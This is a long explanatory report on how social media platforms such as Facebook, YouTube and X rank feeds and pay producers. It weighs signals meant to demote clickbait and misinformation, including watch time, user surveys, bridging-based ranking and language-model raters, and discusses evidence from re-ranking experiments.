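expected watch time = probability of a click × average minutes watched after a click

Suppose 12% of users click on the misleading fight video but leave after 15 seconds on average, while 6% click on the real footage and watch for three minutes. The misleading video gets twice as many clicks, but its expected watch time is 1.8 seconds per user, compared with 10.8 seconds for the real footage.

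Views fell by about 20% in one day, and some producers of misleading videos lost much of their income. Goodrow said that the number of visitors held steady and watch time rose. Softpedia, however, reported that total time on the site had fallen along with views, while the average time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95.

The average watch time per video is weak evidence that viewers benefited, because it rises automatically when false starts disappear. If a user clicks on four misleading videos for 15 seconds each before finding one they watch for three minutes, the average is 48 seconds. Without the false starts, the average is three minutes, although the user has watched nothing additional. Total time falls from four minutes to three, so a fall in total time can be good for users.

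Cunningham and colleagues describe the outcome as a short-term drop in clicks and a long-term increase in retention. Their source for YouTube, Goodrow (2021), reports the 20% drop in views but gives no figure for retention, so the size of the long-term gain is unknown.

Ranking by watch time does not reward videos that disappoint viewers immediately, but producers can still profit by making viewers wait. If the person who uploaded the fight adds six minutes of talk before the first punch, and viewers sit through it, the expected watch time triples to 0.54 minutes. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, described viewers who wait for a payoff that never comes. Watch time also rewards content that people watch on impulse and later regret, so ranking by it protects viewers from deception better than from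 their own impulses.

YouTube now helps producers choose titles by watch time. PPC Land reports that since December 2025 YouTube's testing tool has let producers try several titles for one video, and it picks the one that earns the most watch time per showing of the title and thumbnail. Upworthy's editors, by contrast, picked headlines by clicks alone. Under YouTube's rule, a misleading title loses if viewers leave quickly, but it can still win if it keeps them waiting.

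Very long videos can also suit this kind of ranking. 404 Media's *AI Generated 'Boring History' Videos Are Flooding YouTube* describes a two-hour video with an AI-generated voice, made for people to fall asleep to, which had 2.3 million views. The reporter had fallen asleep to YouTube and woke when the voice glitched an hour and a quarter in. If YouTube counts the time a video plays to a sleeping viewer, such a video can collect more watch time than a good documentary. This isn't clearly gaming the ranking, though, because the video gives listeners the dull voice they want at bedtime.

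Other kinds of engagement also seem to predict retention better than clicks. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop mentioned long comments, reposts with added text, bookmarks and following the producer. These take more effort or show a clearer intention. But Facebook's 2018 ranking favoured longer comments, and publishers found that arguments produced many of them.

### Asking users about single posts

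An item-level survey asks a user about one post, for example whether it was worth their time. Platforms show the question to a small random sample of users and train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. The prediction then becomes another term in the value function:

score = w(click) × P(click) + … + w(survey) × P(user would say "worth my time")

A survey of a random sample of users can represent them better than counts of likes or comments, most of which come from a small fraction of users. A survey can also clarify what an action meant. Someone who likes a picture of a singer at an awards show may like the singer, the show or the dress.

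YouTube asks people to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Social Media Today's *YouTube provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work* reports that the company sends out millions of surveys a month, which is still few compared with the number of videos people watch. YouTube trains a model to predict survey answers, and tests it on answers left out of the training data.

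The predictions are usually weak. One platform in the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, though it could do better in some cases. A correlation of 0.2 means the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in answers.

Even so, a weak prediction can help when a feed has many posts to choose from. If both predictions and answers follow a bell curve, the 10% of posts with the highest predictions will get answers that are, on average, 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. About 64% of them will get a better-than-average answer, compared with 50% of randomly chosen posts. A platform that makes this choice billions of times a day could noticeably improve the average feed, even if it is often wrong about a particular post.

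Facebook tested a "worth your time" prediction in its ranking of political posts for 15 days in 2020. Cunningham and colleagues report that views of misinformation fell by 12%. That reduction is useful, and it came from a question that doesn't mention truth, but the test was too short for producers to adapt.

Survey answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. For instance, asking users whether a post angers them often gets significantly different results from asking whether it would anger others. People also tend to choose four or five on a five-point scale, which makes it hard to tell good posts from excellent ones. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" through "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

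A platform can also word a survey question to get a result it already wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Demoting posts that users call bad for the world is easier to defend than demoting those the company calls false. But if staff tried many questions and kept the one whose answers agreed with their misinformation classifier, those answers are not independent evidence that the classifier was right.

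Satisfaction is a poor test of truth. Goodrow acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube says its surveys show that few viewers are satisfied by borderline videos, but a feed can learn to identify those few. For news and science, YouTube therefore lets its human evaluators' ratings of accuracy and authority override the predicted survey responses.

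Producers can't choose who answers a random survey, so surveys are harder to game than likes. Producers can still write posts that people feel they ought to approve of, such as an invented story about a generous stranger. They may also be able to raise a post's predicted survey answer without changing any real answers. Many platforms base these predictions partly on engagement, so a post with enough likes could get a high prediction because well-liked posts usually get high answers. The platform would have to keep surveying users about new posts to notice that likes no longer predicted survey answers.

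Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used item-level surveys. But Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* finds that surveys are far from widespread as ranking signals, because they need careful wording, get inconsistent answers and can annoy users. Some companies use them mainly to evaluate changes. Pinterest, for example, surveys users about qualities such as inspiration before it launches a new model. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

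Platforms also survey people about a whole visit or week. In 2023 YouTube asked some users what was wrong with their homepage that day, with "too many 'clickbait' videos" among the options. Meta asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had recently seen misinformation or links to pages with too many adverts. Platforms can't use these answers to rank single posts, but they can use them to check whether a new signal has reduced the experiences it was meant to reduce. The answers may also reveal clickbait that a classifier misses.

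### Complaints and the "X" button

Most posts on Facebook and Instagram have a small "X" that removes them from the feed. Facebook used such feedback to train a model that predicts how likely a user is to dislike a post. Adding this prediction to the ranking made users' answers on several surveys more favourable and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

| Survey question | Change after adding predicted dislike |
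|---|---|
| Worth your time | +3.3% |
| Helps to understand political issues | +3.9% |
| Leads to useful political discussions | +4.3% |

These figures come from a leaked 2022 document that Cunningham and colleagues cite. They are encouraging because the surveys measured something other than use of the button, so the model did more than reduce the behaviour it had learned to predict. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how long the test ran or what happened to time spent on Facebook.

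Negative reactions are rare. Facebook found about one for every 200 positive reactions, so the model has much less to learn from. But Jonathan Stray, who co-wrote the workshop paper, says in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that people use the "X" much more than most other controls because it is on every post. A small design decision can therefore determine how good the signal is. PPC Land notes that YouTube replaced the dislike button on its short videos with a heart in June 2026.

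A rival can game complaints by organising people to make them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Twitter in which users reported posts or accounts to benefit themselves or a cause. Platforms respond by capping the effect of complaints or by giving each user a trust score that determines how much their reports count.

Complaints from many different kinds of people are harder to organise. Facebook added up such complaints for each account, as well as for each post, and found that they identified low-quality content. Using them improved answers to "is this high quality?" by more than 2%. But a false story that flatters its readers will get few complaints from them, and if the feed shows it mainly to people who believe it, the platform may never receive complaints from anyone else.

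### Letting users set the feed

Users could also tell a platform directly what they want, but few do. Stray puts the share who use ranking controls at 1% or 2%, and most platforms at the workshop reported single-digit percentages. Defaults make a large difference. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to choose to, while 35% left the numbers hidden when Meta hid them by default.

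Low use also limits the effect on producers. Suppose 2% of users ask for less clickbait and the feed stops showing them any. If those users are typical, a copied story that cost $1 and would have earned $5 now earns $4.90, so its producer has almost no reason to change it.

On 13 October 2026, Facebook introduced controls that let users make requests in ordinary language. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a list of each user's predicted interests. The user can add or remove topics, or type a request to a chatbot, and the changes immediately affect both the main feed and short videos. Facebook is also adding follow-up questions for people who mark a post as interesting or not interesting.

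Instagram's version of the list began as a test in October 2025 and reached the main feed in 2026. Instagram says its system had long grouped similar posts, but represented the groups only as numerical coordinates. Language models can now give a group a name, such as "men's fashion", that users can recognise and remove.

Hutchinson gives no usage figures for Facebook's new controls, and the controls are too recent to show whether more than a few percent of people will use them. The follow-up questions seem more promising than the chatbot because they appear after an action that some people already take. Participants at the workshop doubted that many users would write whole sentences when so few use simpler controls. However, one platform increased use of its controls up to tenfold by prompting people, introducing the controls at signup or making them easier to find.

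Requesting a topic also does little to specify quality. Someone who asks for more local history may get careful articles or generated videos full of errors, and both match the request. If the user asks for "no clickbait", the system still needs a way to recognise clickbait. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes work that went beyond topics by using language models to sort users' feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness, but those users depended on the models to classify posts as wise.

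Meta's other experiment with typed requests shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such controls. On Threads, its text-based network, a request to the feed lasts three days. Meta hasn't disclosed how much weight a request gets against the usual signals, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. A control with very little weight could be popular and still leave clickbait at the top of the feed.

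### Judging the source

Facebook has also used signals about where a post comes from. One of these, called "click gap", compares a website's popularity on Facebook with its popularity elsewhere. Suppose two sites each get 100,000 visits a month from Facebook, but one gets another 400,000 from elsewhere and the other gets only 5,000. Both may do equally well in the feed, but the second gets 95% of its visits from Facebook, as we would expect of a site built to exploit the ranking.

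A similar signal, "search gap", uses the traffic a page gets from search engines. Network centrality uses links between websites instead of visits. In calculations like Google's original PageRank, a link counts for more if it comes from a site that many important sites link to. A thousand new sites that link only to each other therefore do little to raise one another's scores.

These signals don't require anyone to judge whether a story is true, and rewording a headline doesn't affect them. They also make it harder to replace a banned website, because a new domain has no visitors or links from elsewhere. That matters a great deal if penalties work mainly when an operator can't easily start again.

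An operator could try to buy visits from other sources, or buy an old domain that reputable sites still link to. Either would raise a cost that is otherwise close to zero. It is simpler to post pictures and videos that don't link to any website. The page networks that copied popular posts could do this, and so can anyone who makes AI slop.

An honest new site has as little standing as a new clickbait site. A local news site that starts on Facebook may get nearly all its readers there in its first year. Cunningham and colleagues list click gap, search gap and network centrality among Facebook's signals but report no tests of them, so it isn't clear how many honest new sites lost readers or how much clickbait the signals stopped.

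### Approval from people who usually disagree

In an engagement count, 1,000 likes from one political camp count the same as 1,000 likes from both. Ranking by diverse engagement, also called bridging-based ranking, favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. A simple version scores each post by its approval rate in whichever group likes it less.

In this invented example, each post reaches 800 Democrats and 200 Republicans.

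| Post | Democrats who like it | Republicans who like it | Total likes | Lower of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a Republican senator | 30% | 2% | 244 | 2% |
| Generated picture of a puppy | 22% | 22% | 220 | 22% |
| Report on local flooding | 20% | 18% | 196 | 18% |

The attack ranks first by total likes and last by the lower rate. The post reached four times as many Democrats, but this does not affect the second ranking.

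Community Notes, which began at Twitter under the name Birdwatch, works on a related principle. Users write notes that add context to posts, and others rate whether the notes are helpful. The system infers the main division among raters from their past ratings, so it doesn't need data on anyone's party. It then favours notes that get good ratings from both sides. In 2022 Twitter's researchers found that people considered such notes more helpful and that the notes were better at correcting false information.

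In 2020, an internal Facebook study of comments similarly reported that content with a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality. Diverse engagement was associated with more respectful language and less engagement with bullying comments. This correlation comes from existing comments, so it doesn't show what would happen if people started writing comments to win diverse approval.

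Ranking by diverse engagement puts the puppy picture first because nobody in either party objects to it, even though it may come from a page that posts 1,000 generated pictures a month. Much clickbait also has nothing to do with politics, and a headline about what someone found under her couch cushions can disappoint Democrats and Republicans equally. Diverse engagement should therefore work better against partisan fake news than against slop or teasing headlines, unless the platform measures approval after people have read the article.

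It can also penalise accurate reports that one side dislikes. If a senator really has taken a bribe, the senator's supporters may reject the story for the same reason they would reject an invented one. Both sides can also approve of a false health tip. Most ratings divide people by politics, and the system can't infer from that division whether either group knows any medicine.

An operator could game the system by running accounts that behave like members of each side for a while and then approve the same post. This takes more work than buying likes, because the accounts need a believable history of disagreement. The system must also wait for ratings from both sides, and a false story can reach much of its audience in the meantime.

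Smaller platforms have also designed feeds around differences of opinion. Sparkable, a non-profit network, gives more visibility to posts rated highly by users who have disagreed about other topics. Dailymotion, a video platform, announced a feed in 2023 that adds videos with different opinions on subjects a user enjoys. The Knight-Georgetown Institute presents the two together, but only Sparkable's method requires approval from users who have disagreed with each other. Without that requirement, the opposing videos a feed adds could just as easily be insulting.

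### Dropping comments and shares for political posts

A platform can also remove a signal that causes trouble instead of adding a new one. Facebook did this in 2021, when it stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop also reported modifying their ranking for political and health content. Stray told Hendrix that they were doing the same thing as Facebook, but the workshop's rules prevented him from naming them.

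This takes away much of the reward for starting an argument, and the platform only has to recognise which posts are political, not which are false or hostile. But every political post loses those points, including one that people share because it explains how to vote.

Removing comments and shares also does little about clickbait. In the worked example of two posts, the clickbait scored 0.25 and the honest post 0.17. With only clicks left, the clickbait still scores higher, at 0.09 to 0.04. Its relative lead grows because the honest post loses its advantage in shares. Facebook's real value function has many more terms, but any platform that removes shares should check whether the remaining signals are easier to game.

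A producer can also avoid the political label. An invented story about an actor insulting voters might count as celebrity news and still earn points for comments. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for over four years and co-wrote the workshop paper, thinks platforms should replace the engagement terms they remove with rewards for quality, so that they don't simply show less politics.

Neither Hendrix nor Cunningham and colleagues report a test of the 2021 change on its own. Facebook began showing more news again in 2025, so the rule may no longer apply.

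### Experiments that re-rank real feeds

Researchers no longer need a platform's permission to test a different ranking. Participants install a browser extension that intercepts their feed, sends it to the researchers' server and shows it in a new order. Researchers can rearrange the posts the platform selected and sometimes add posts from elsewhere, but *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to this method, notes that they have less and less access to the posts the platform considered but didn't show.

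*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later version in *Science*, 2025) used this method with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans on X during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features made up about 11% of the average feed. For a week, the researchers moved these posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'.

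Moving the hostile posts down reduced exposure to them by 91%. Afterwards, those participants felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale than the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 4.1. Adding hostile posts made people 2.5 degrees colder. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but the effect on emotions had disappeared by the final survey. Most participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X.

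Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in engagement and conclude that any effect would be small, but their data don't rule out a larger one. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, against 4.96% in the comparison group, and reshared 0.46%, against 0.74%. These rates are 16% and 38% lower in relative terms. The differences may be due to chance, but a platform would want a bigger test before assuming that showing fewer hostile posts doesn't reduce engagement.

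*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger and longer test. Its main sample was 9,386 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit on desktop computers between September 2024 and February 2025. The extension gave some of them the usual feeds and the rest one of five new rankings, three of which had won a competition among researchers. The table shows the effects on an index of hostility between parties, measured in standard deviations.

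| Ranking | What it changed | Effect on hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took an unexpected side | Not significant |
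| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties' average supporters would probably value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible outlets on topics that suited the user | −0.044 |

All five estimates point towards less hostility, with an average of −0.027. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. These effects are small, but participants at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said that even large ranking changes usually shift such broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

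The pooled result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but Stray and colleagues had planned to examine ten outcomes. If none had changed, ten independent tests at that level would produce at least one significant result 40% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation because Piccardi and colleagues found a similar result. Still, the two teams measured slightly different things, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey.

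The effect on time spent depended on the platform. People spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. This suggests that X's usual ranking didn't maximize time on the site, at least for these users. Removing hostile posts doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

Users reported a slightly worse experience, by 0.038 standard deviations. The largest declines were under "Add News" (−0.068) and "Challenging Stereotypes" (−0.064). Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that the added posts may have replaced ones from accounts people had chosen to follow. "Add News" didn't improve people's knowledge of the news either. Of the two rankings that clearly reduced hostility, only "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" did so without a significant fall in the experience score.

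Neither experiment tested a ranking against clickbait or invented stories. Like Facebook's holdouts, they couldn't show how producers would respond. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for all its users, because politicians and journalists would have a reason to be more constructive. That depends on whether the ranking rewards posts for being constructive or only for sounding constructive.

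### Language models as raters

Both experiments used language models or similar classifiers to rate posts. These can rate a post before anyone has clicked on it, while watch time, complaints and diverse approval can only be measured after people have seen it. Piccardi and colleagues' system scored and reordered a feed in about three seconds. They report that its ratings agreed with those of trained human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

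A language model's rating of a post is still a guess about what people would think of it. The Diverse Approval feed ranked posts by a model's estimate of how valuable, interesting and engaging average Republicans and Democrats would find them, rather than by approval from actual supporters of each party. This ranking had no significant effect on hostility and reduced the time people spent on X. We can't tell from the experiment whether approval across parties was the wrong signal to rank by or the model was bad at predicting it.

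Producers can use language models too. Someone who writes 25 versions of a post can have a similar model rate them all, then publish the top-rated one. Upworthy's editors did much the same by testing versions on visitors, but this method needs no visitors. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the best of 25 independent versions will score about two standard deviations above their average. If the correlation between rating and real quality is 0.5, that version will be only about one standard deviation above average in quality. If the versions differ only in phrases that raise the model's rating without improving the post, it won't be better at all.

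Keeping the rating model private would slow this down, though producers could still learn from which posts spread. The platform could also show people a random sample of the highest-rated posts and ask whether each was worth reading. If fewer people said yes while the ratings stayed high, producers would probably have learned to write for the model.

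## Do platforms gain or lose by acting against manipulated content?

Platforms can detect some clickbait and rank by signals that are harder to game than clicks. Both cost money and sometimes reduce engagement, so how much a company does depends partly on what it expects to gain.

One view is that platforms tolerate manipulated posts because they profit from them. They sell adverts between posts, so they earn more when users look at more posts, whoever made them. Landymore (2026), in *Meta Caught Paying Nazis to Post on Facebook*, quotes Kaz Ross, who studies right-wing extremism, as saying that Meta's financial model rewards creators for getting engagement. Facebook's record gives this view some support. The company took a 30% cut of advertising revenue from Instant Articles while clickbait farms were using the programme. In 2020, Zuckerberg was reluctant to limit reshares more widely if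 that meant losing many "meaningful social interactions".

The other view is that platforms mainly want people to keep coming back, and that deceptive posts drive them away. Cunningham argues that company leaders would give up a lot of engagement for a lasting rise in daily users. Most listed platform companies report their number of active users every quarter, and he knows of none that reports total engagement. If he is right, the interests of companies and users overlap. YouTube accepted a 20% drop in views in 2012, which fits this account.

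Zuckerberg's reluctance in 2020 does not seem to fit, but Cunningham offers an explanation. Comments give other people a reason to return, and an experiment on individual users misses much of that benefit. A company that cares only about retention might therefore accept a slightly worse retention result in a test if people comment more. A decision to protect comments could serve either aim, so outsiders will find it hard to tell the two views apart.

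Cunningham and Allen are former insiders who have seen experiments that outsiders can't check. Their accounts aren't independent, however, because Allen commented on Cunningham's essay, which credits him with two of its examples.

### Low-quality and sensitive posts

Whether a platform gains from demoting a post depends on what is wrong with the post. Cunningham distinguishes low-quality content from sensitive content, which may offend or harm people.

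| | Low-quality content | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Clickbait, scams, copied posts, links to advert farms | Nudity, abuse, hate speech, hyper-partisan politics |
| Predicted engagement | Often high | Often high |
| Usual effect of demotion on retention | Rises | Often falls |

Clickbait gives readers less than the headline promised, whereas people who follow an insulting commentator usually get the insults they came for. Platforms that surveyed users about sensitive posts were often disappointed to find fairly positive attitudes toward those posts.

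The long-run tests at Facebook and YouTube are part of the evidence that demoting low-quality posts helps retention. The evidence on sensitive posts is thinner. Cunningham cites a 2023 study by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, in which hiding the most toxic 7% of Facebook posts reduced the amount of content people consumed by 20%. That would mean each hidden post had kept people reading almost two others. Cunningham finds this implausibly high and suspects that the two groups may have lost different kinds of participants. His text also describes sensitive content as good for retention, but a table in his appendix gives the correlation as zero. In Stray and colleagues' experiments, new rankings slightly reduced time spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X, so any loss probably varies by platform.

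Platforms nonetheless spend a lot on moderating sensitive content. Cunningham puts content moderation at around 5% of total costs for many of them, although sensitive content typically affects retention by only about 0.1% or less. Some leaders feel a duty not to spread harmful posts, and advertisers, app stores, regulators and journalists also complain about such posts. A company that acts because of outside pressure may stop when the pressure changes, but it would still have a commercial reason to demote clickbait.

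### Which kind is a partisan falsehood?

Cunningham treats misinformation as a special case. It should disappoint readers and reduce retention because it is false, but much of it concerns sensitive subjects such as race, vaccines and party politics, and it often supports what they already believe.

The difference may lie in when people discover the deception. Someone who clicks on a teasing headline knows within seconds that the article is empty, but a person reading an invented story about a politician they dislike may enjoy it and never learn that it is false. Cunningham writes that people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time".

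Facebook's 2020 test of a "worth your time" prediction seems to contradict this, because it reduced views of misinformation. Both findings could be true if most people dislike a false story but those who agree with its politics like it. A personalised feed would show the story mainly to those who agree. For them, a partisan falsehood is more like sensitive content than clickbait, and the platform has little commercial reason to demote it.

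Meta's changes of January 2025 roughly followed this line. In the United States, the company stopped demoting posts because of fact-checks, but kept the option of reducing the reach of hoaxes that create "a particularly bad user or product experience", such as some commercial hoaxes. The quoted wording appears in *As Facebook abandons fact-checking, it's also offering bonuses for viral content* (Silverman, 2025), an investigation by a ProPublica reporter. According to TheFly, Casey Newton of the newsletter *Platformer* cited unnamed sources and an internal document in reporting that Meta had also dismantled a system for limiting viral hoaxes and told its ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation.

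Newton described the changes as an attempt to win favour with the incoming Trump administration. Meta said it made them because it was removing or demoting too many posts by mistake. Either would be a reason for Meta to leave political falsehoods alone, even if it doesn't believe that such posts bring users back.

### Why action is slow even where it would pay

Engineers can check a click prediction within minutes, because the user either clicks or doesn't, and every post shown adds another example for free. To predict quality, staff must first agree on what it means and then pay people to label examples. Facebook trained its clickbait classifier on hundreds of thousands of labelled headlines, a tiny fraction of the number of clicks it records in a day. If the labels reflect the wrong idea of quality, the model can match them perfectly and still make the feed worse.

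Artificial intelligence is making labels cheaper, though someone must still decide what counts as misleading. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI tools already handled half of Meta's content review and that the company wanted them to handle 90% by the end of 2026.

Companies add to the delay by judging many teams on short-term engagement, because it is easier to measure than retention. When Facebook tested removing its terms for clickbait and advert-heavy sites, activity fell only in the long run. A team that proposed adding those terms could therefore have missed its target even though the change benefited the company.

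Platforms also want to avoid looking like judges of political truth. In 2016, critics attacked Facebook for letting staff choose "trending" topics. According to Cunningham, the company then replaced many projects that relied on human judgement with automatic systems. Complaints about a demotion usually come from the publishers who lose traffic, and they may have political allies. Users who believed a false story have no reason to complain, so managers hear mostly about stories they wrongly demoted rather than false ones they missed.

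These reasons explain why the company acted slowly against clickbait without assuming that it wanted clickbait. They explain less of what happened in 2020, when Facebook had a tested way to reduce false content and its chief executive limited its use.

### How platforms pay producers

A platform that lets copied posts spread can lose good producers as well as users. Cunningham thinks this happened to Facebook, where copying helped drive people who made original posts to Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. Facebook tried to attract producers with money, but this often backfired because people who post for money are often not the ones a platform wants.

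Every major platform now has a scheme for paying producers, according to Tech Policy Press, and posts earn more when they get more views and engagement. The table gives the main terms, with 2025 figures for YouTube and TikTok.

| Platform | What it pays for | Who can earn |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Performance of public videos, photos, stories and text posts | Producers whom Meta invites |
| X | Views of original posts in the main feed by paying subscribers | Subscribers with 500 verified followers and 500,000 main-feed views by verified users in 90 days |
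| YouTube | A share of the advertising revenue from the producer's videos | Channels with 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours watched in a year or 10 million views of short videos in 90 days |
| TikTok | Views of original videos longer than a minute | Accounts with 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in 30 days |

Facebook's current scheme for paying producers, Content Monetization, dates from 2024 and combines several older ones. Fortune (2025) reported in March that Facebook had invited one million producers and that earnings would depend on engagement, total views and plays. Facebook paid producers nearly $3 billion in 2025, 35% more than in 2024, according to Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026). Short videos earned 60% of the money.

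IBTimes UK's *Is Facebook Paying People to Make You Angry?* estimates that there were 16.2 million paid accounts in 2025, which works out to an average of about $185 each. A few large accounts probably earned most of the total. But even $185 would pay for more than 9,000 generated pictures at 2 cents each.

In March 2026 Meta said it would put more emphasis on original content, longer watch time, deeper engagement and "qualified" views, meaning those that may be eligible for payment. Producers can see roughly what they earn per 1,000 qualified views. The Conversation's *Meta's Money-for-Clicks Model* notes that Meta doesn't disclose how it weights these signals or decides whom to invite.

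Meta also began to offer guaranteed payments to producers who are popular on other platforms. For three months, someone with at least 100,000 followers on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube can earn $1,000 a month, and someone with more than a million can earn $3,000. They must post at least 15 short videos in 30 days, according to The Next Web's *Facebook will pay TikTok and YouTube creators up to $3,000 a month*. Someone who posts only 15 therefore earns about $67 or $200 per video. A fixed payment gives producers less reason to exaggerate, because a misleading title doesn't raise it. However, the same producers immediately join Content Monetization, which pays more for more views. AI-generated videos qualify if they are original to the producer.

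YouTube and Facebook tightened their rules in July 2025. YouTube updated its payment policy on repetitive and mass-produced videos, Search Engine Journal reports. Days later, Facebook announced that accounts that repeatedly copied others would lose reach and, for a time, access to payments, according to PPC Land (2025).

### How payment restores the incentive

An operator who earns from an advert-filled website gets nothing until a user leaves the feed to visit it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of viewers click and that 1,000 visits earn $5. The operator then makes 10 cents per 1,000 views of the post. If the platform pays more than that for views, the operator is better off without a website. A generated picture that costs 2 cents would then pay for itself within 200 views, and because it needs no link, demoting links to advert-heavy pages wouldn't affect it.

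A company can reduce the reach of engagement-seeking posts with one system and pay for engagement with another. The Conversation distinguishes three decisions a platform makes about a post: whether to allow it, how widely to distribute it and whether to pay for it. At Facebook's scale, the systems that make these decisions may not operate consistently.

X's experience shows how quickly producers learn to game a payment rule. According to PPC Land, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that about half of the spam in replies came from people who used Telegram groups to game the payment scheme. In early 2026, X stopped paying for replies and began paying only for views by Premium subscribers in the main feed. X also announced in *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (2026) that it had more than doubled its payment pool. A larger pool makes gaming more profitable if the new rule is also easy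 to game. Since X's ranking counts predicted likes and replies, producers could still benefit from provoking them.

By April, Bier was complaining that stolen reposts and clickbait had crowded out original producers. Social Media Today reports that X cut payments to accounts that mainly repost other people's content to 60% of their usual level, with another 20% cut to follow. X also planned a permanent deduction for people who put "BREAKING" on every post. A copied post costs so little to make that 40% of its former income would often still be a profit. Operators might need to post more to keep their income, which X doesn't want.

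Bier also proposed to stop rewarding people for posting about the politics of other countries. That would have directly targeted the business model of Veles, but also affected foreign correspondents and emigrants. Elon Musk, who owns X, halted the plan after several users he favoured complained.

TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* objected that X was penalising behaviour its own scheme had encouraged. To join, producers had needed 5 million views in three months, which favoured those who could repeatedly attract a large audience. Allegra Jacchia, an X product manager, later more or less agreed, saying that the incentives had become misaligned and that starting again was better than adding more exceptions (Oparada, 2026, *Elon Musk's X Announces Final Revenue Sharing Payout Date for Creators*).

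X ended the old scheme on 7 September 2026. Its replacement pays only for original content, which includes commentary and analysis but not copied videos or posts with minor changes, according to Pulse Nigeria's *If you make money from X, things have changed* (2026). Payment still depends on views. X's *Original Content Rewards Program* counts a view when a paying subscriber has at least half of the post on screen in the main feed, whether or not they value it. A person who invents a false story may therefore still qualify for payment, although anyone who copies it should now earn nothing. The first payments under the new rules were due on 25 September, so it is too early to tell how producers will adapt.

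Platforms could use payment as a stronger control than demotion. Demotion comes too late for the views a false story gets before anyone checks it, but X pays every two weeks, so it can still refuse to pay for those views. To be paid, producers must verify their identity and link a payout method, which makes it harder to start again after a ban. Refusing payment leaves the post visible, so an honest producer penalized by mistake loses money but keeps their audience. Bier relied on this distinction when he promised not to restrict speech or reach. Losing the platform's payments may matter little, though, to operators who have their own websites or political sponsors.

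### Paid accounts that broke the rules

Meta's rules bar payment for clickbait and for content that its fact-checkers label false. What To Fix, a non-profit that studies platform payments, and Raskrinkavanje, a Bosnian fact-checking organisation, tested how well Meta enforced the rule on false content. Raskrinkavanje picked 290 Facebook pages that had each received at least ten fact-checks between 2020 and 2025 (What To Fix, *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers*, 2026). The researchers compared the dates of those fact-checks with an archive of Meta's disclosures about which accounts were in its payment schemes.

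*Banned but still paid* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that 51 of the pages, or 18%, had been in at least one payment scheme, and that Meta had invited nine to join the new one. One invited account had 464 fact-checks. Another page received 30 "false" ratings before Meta suspended its payments. Of the accounts that lost access, 84% got it back, more than half of them in under a month. What To Fix found that Meta applied restrictions to a single payment scheme instead of the whole account, so a page could lose one source of income and keep another.

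The 84% is based on a small group, at most the 51 pages that had ever been in a scheme. Most of the 290 pages don't appear to have earned money from Meta, either because the rules worked or because the pages never applied. The study also covers only one small country. But it shows that Meta sometimes had the necessary information and paid anyway, so better detection alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

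In August 2026 several outlets reported that Meta was paying neo-Nazis, drawing on an investigation by ABC News Verify, part of Australia's public broadcaster. The investigation named four accounts that had been in Meta's payment scheme since late 2025. They belonged to the far-right activist Hugo Lennon, the far-right website *The Noticer*, the anti-immigration group March for Australia, and Monica Smit, who had campaigned against lockdowns and whose page carried vaccine misinformation. Landymore's headline goes further than the evidence, since IBTimes UK describes the accounts as linked to either neo-Nazi groups or anti-vaccine activism. Nobody outside Meta knows how much any of them earned.

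Meta declined to discuss the accounts. It said that producers who break its rules can lose their earnings temporarily or permanently, and that policing offensiveness is not its role. This response better explains why the posts were on Facebook than why Meta paid for them. Four accounts out of 16 million can't show how often the screening fails.

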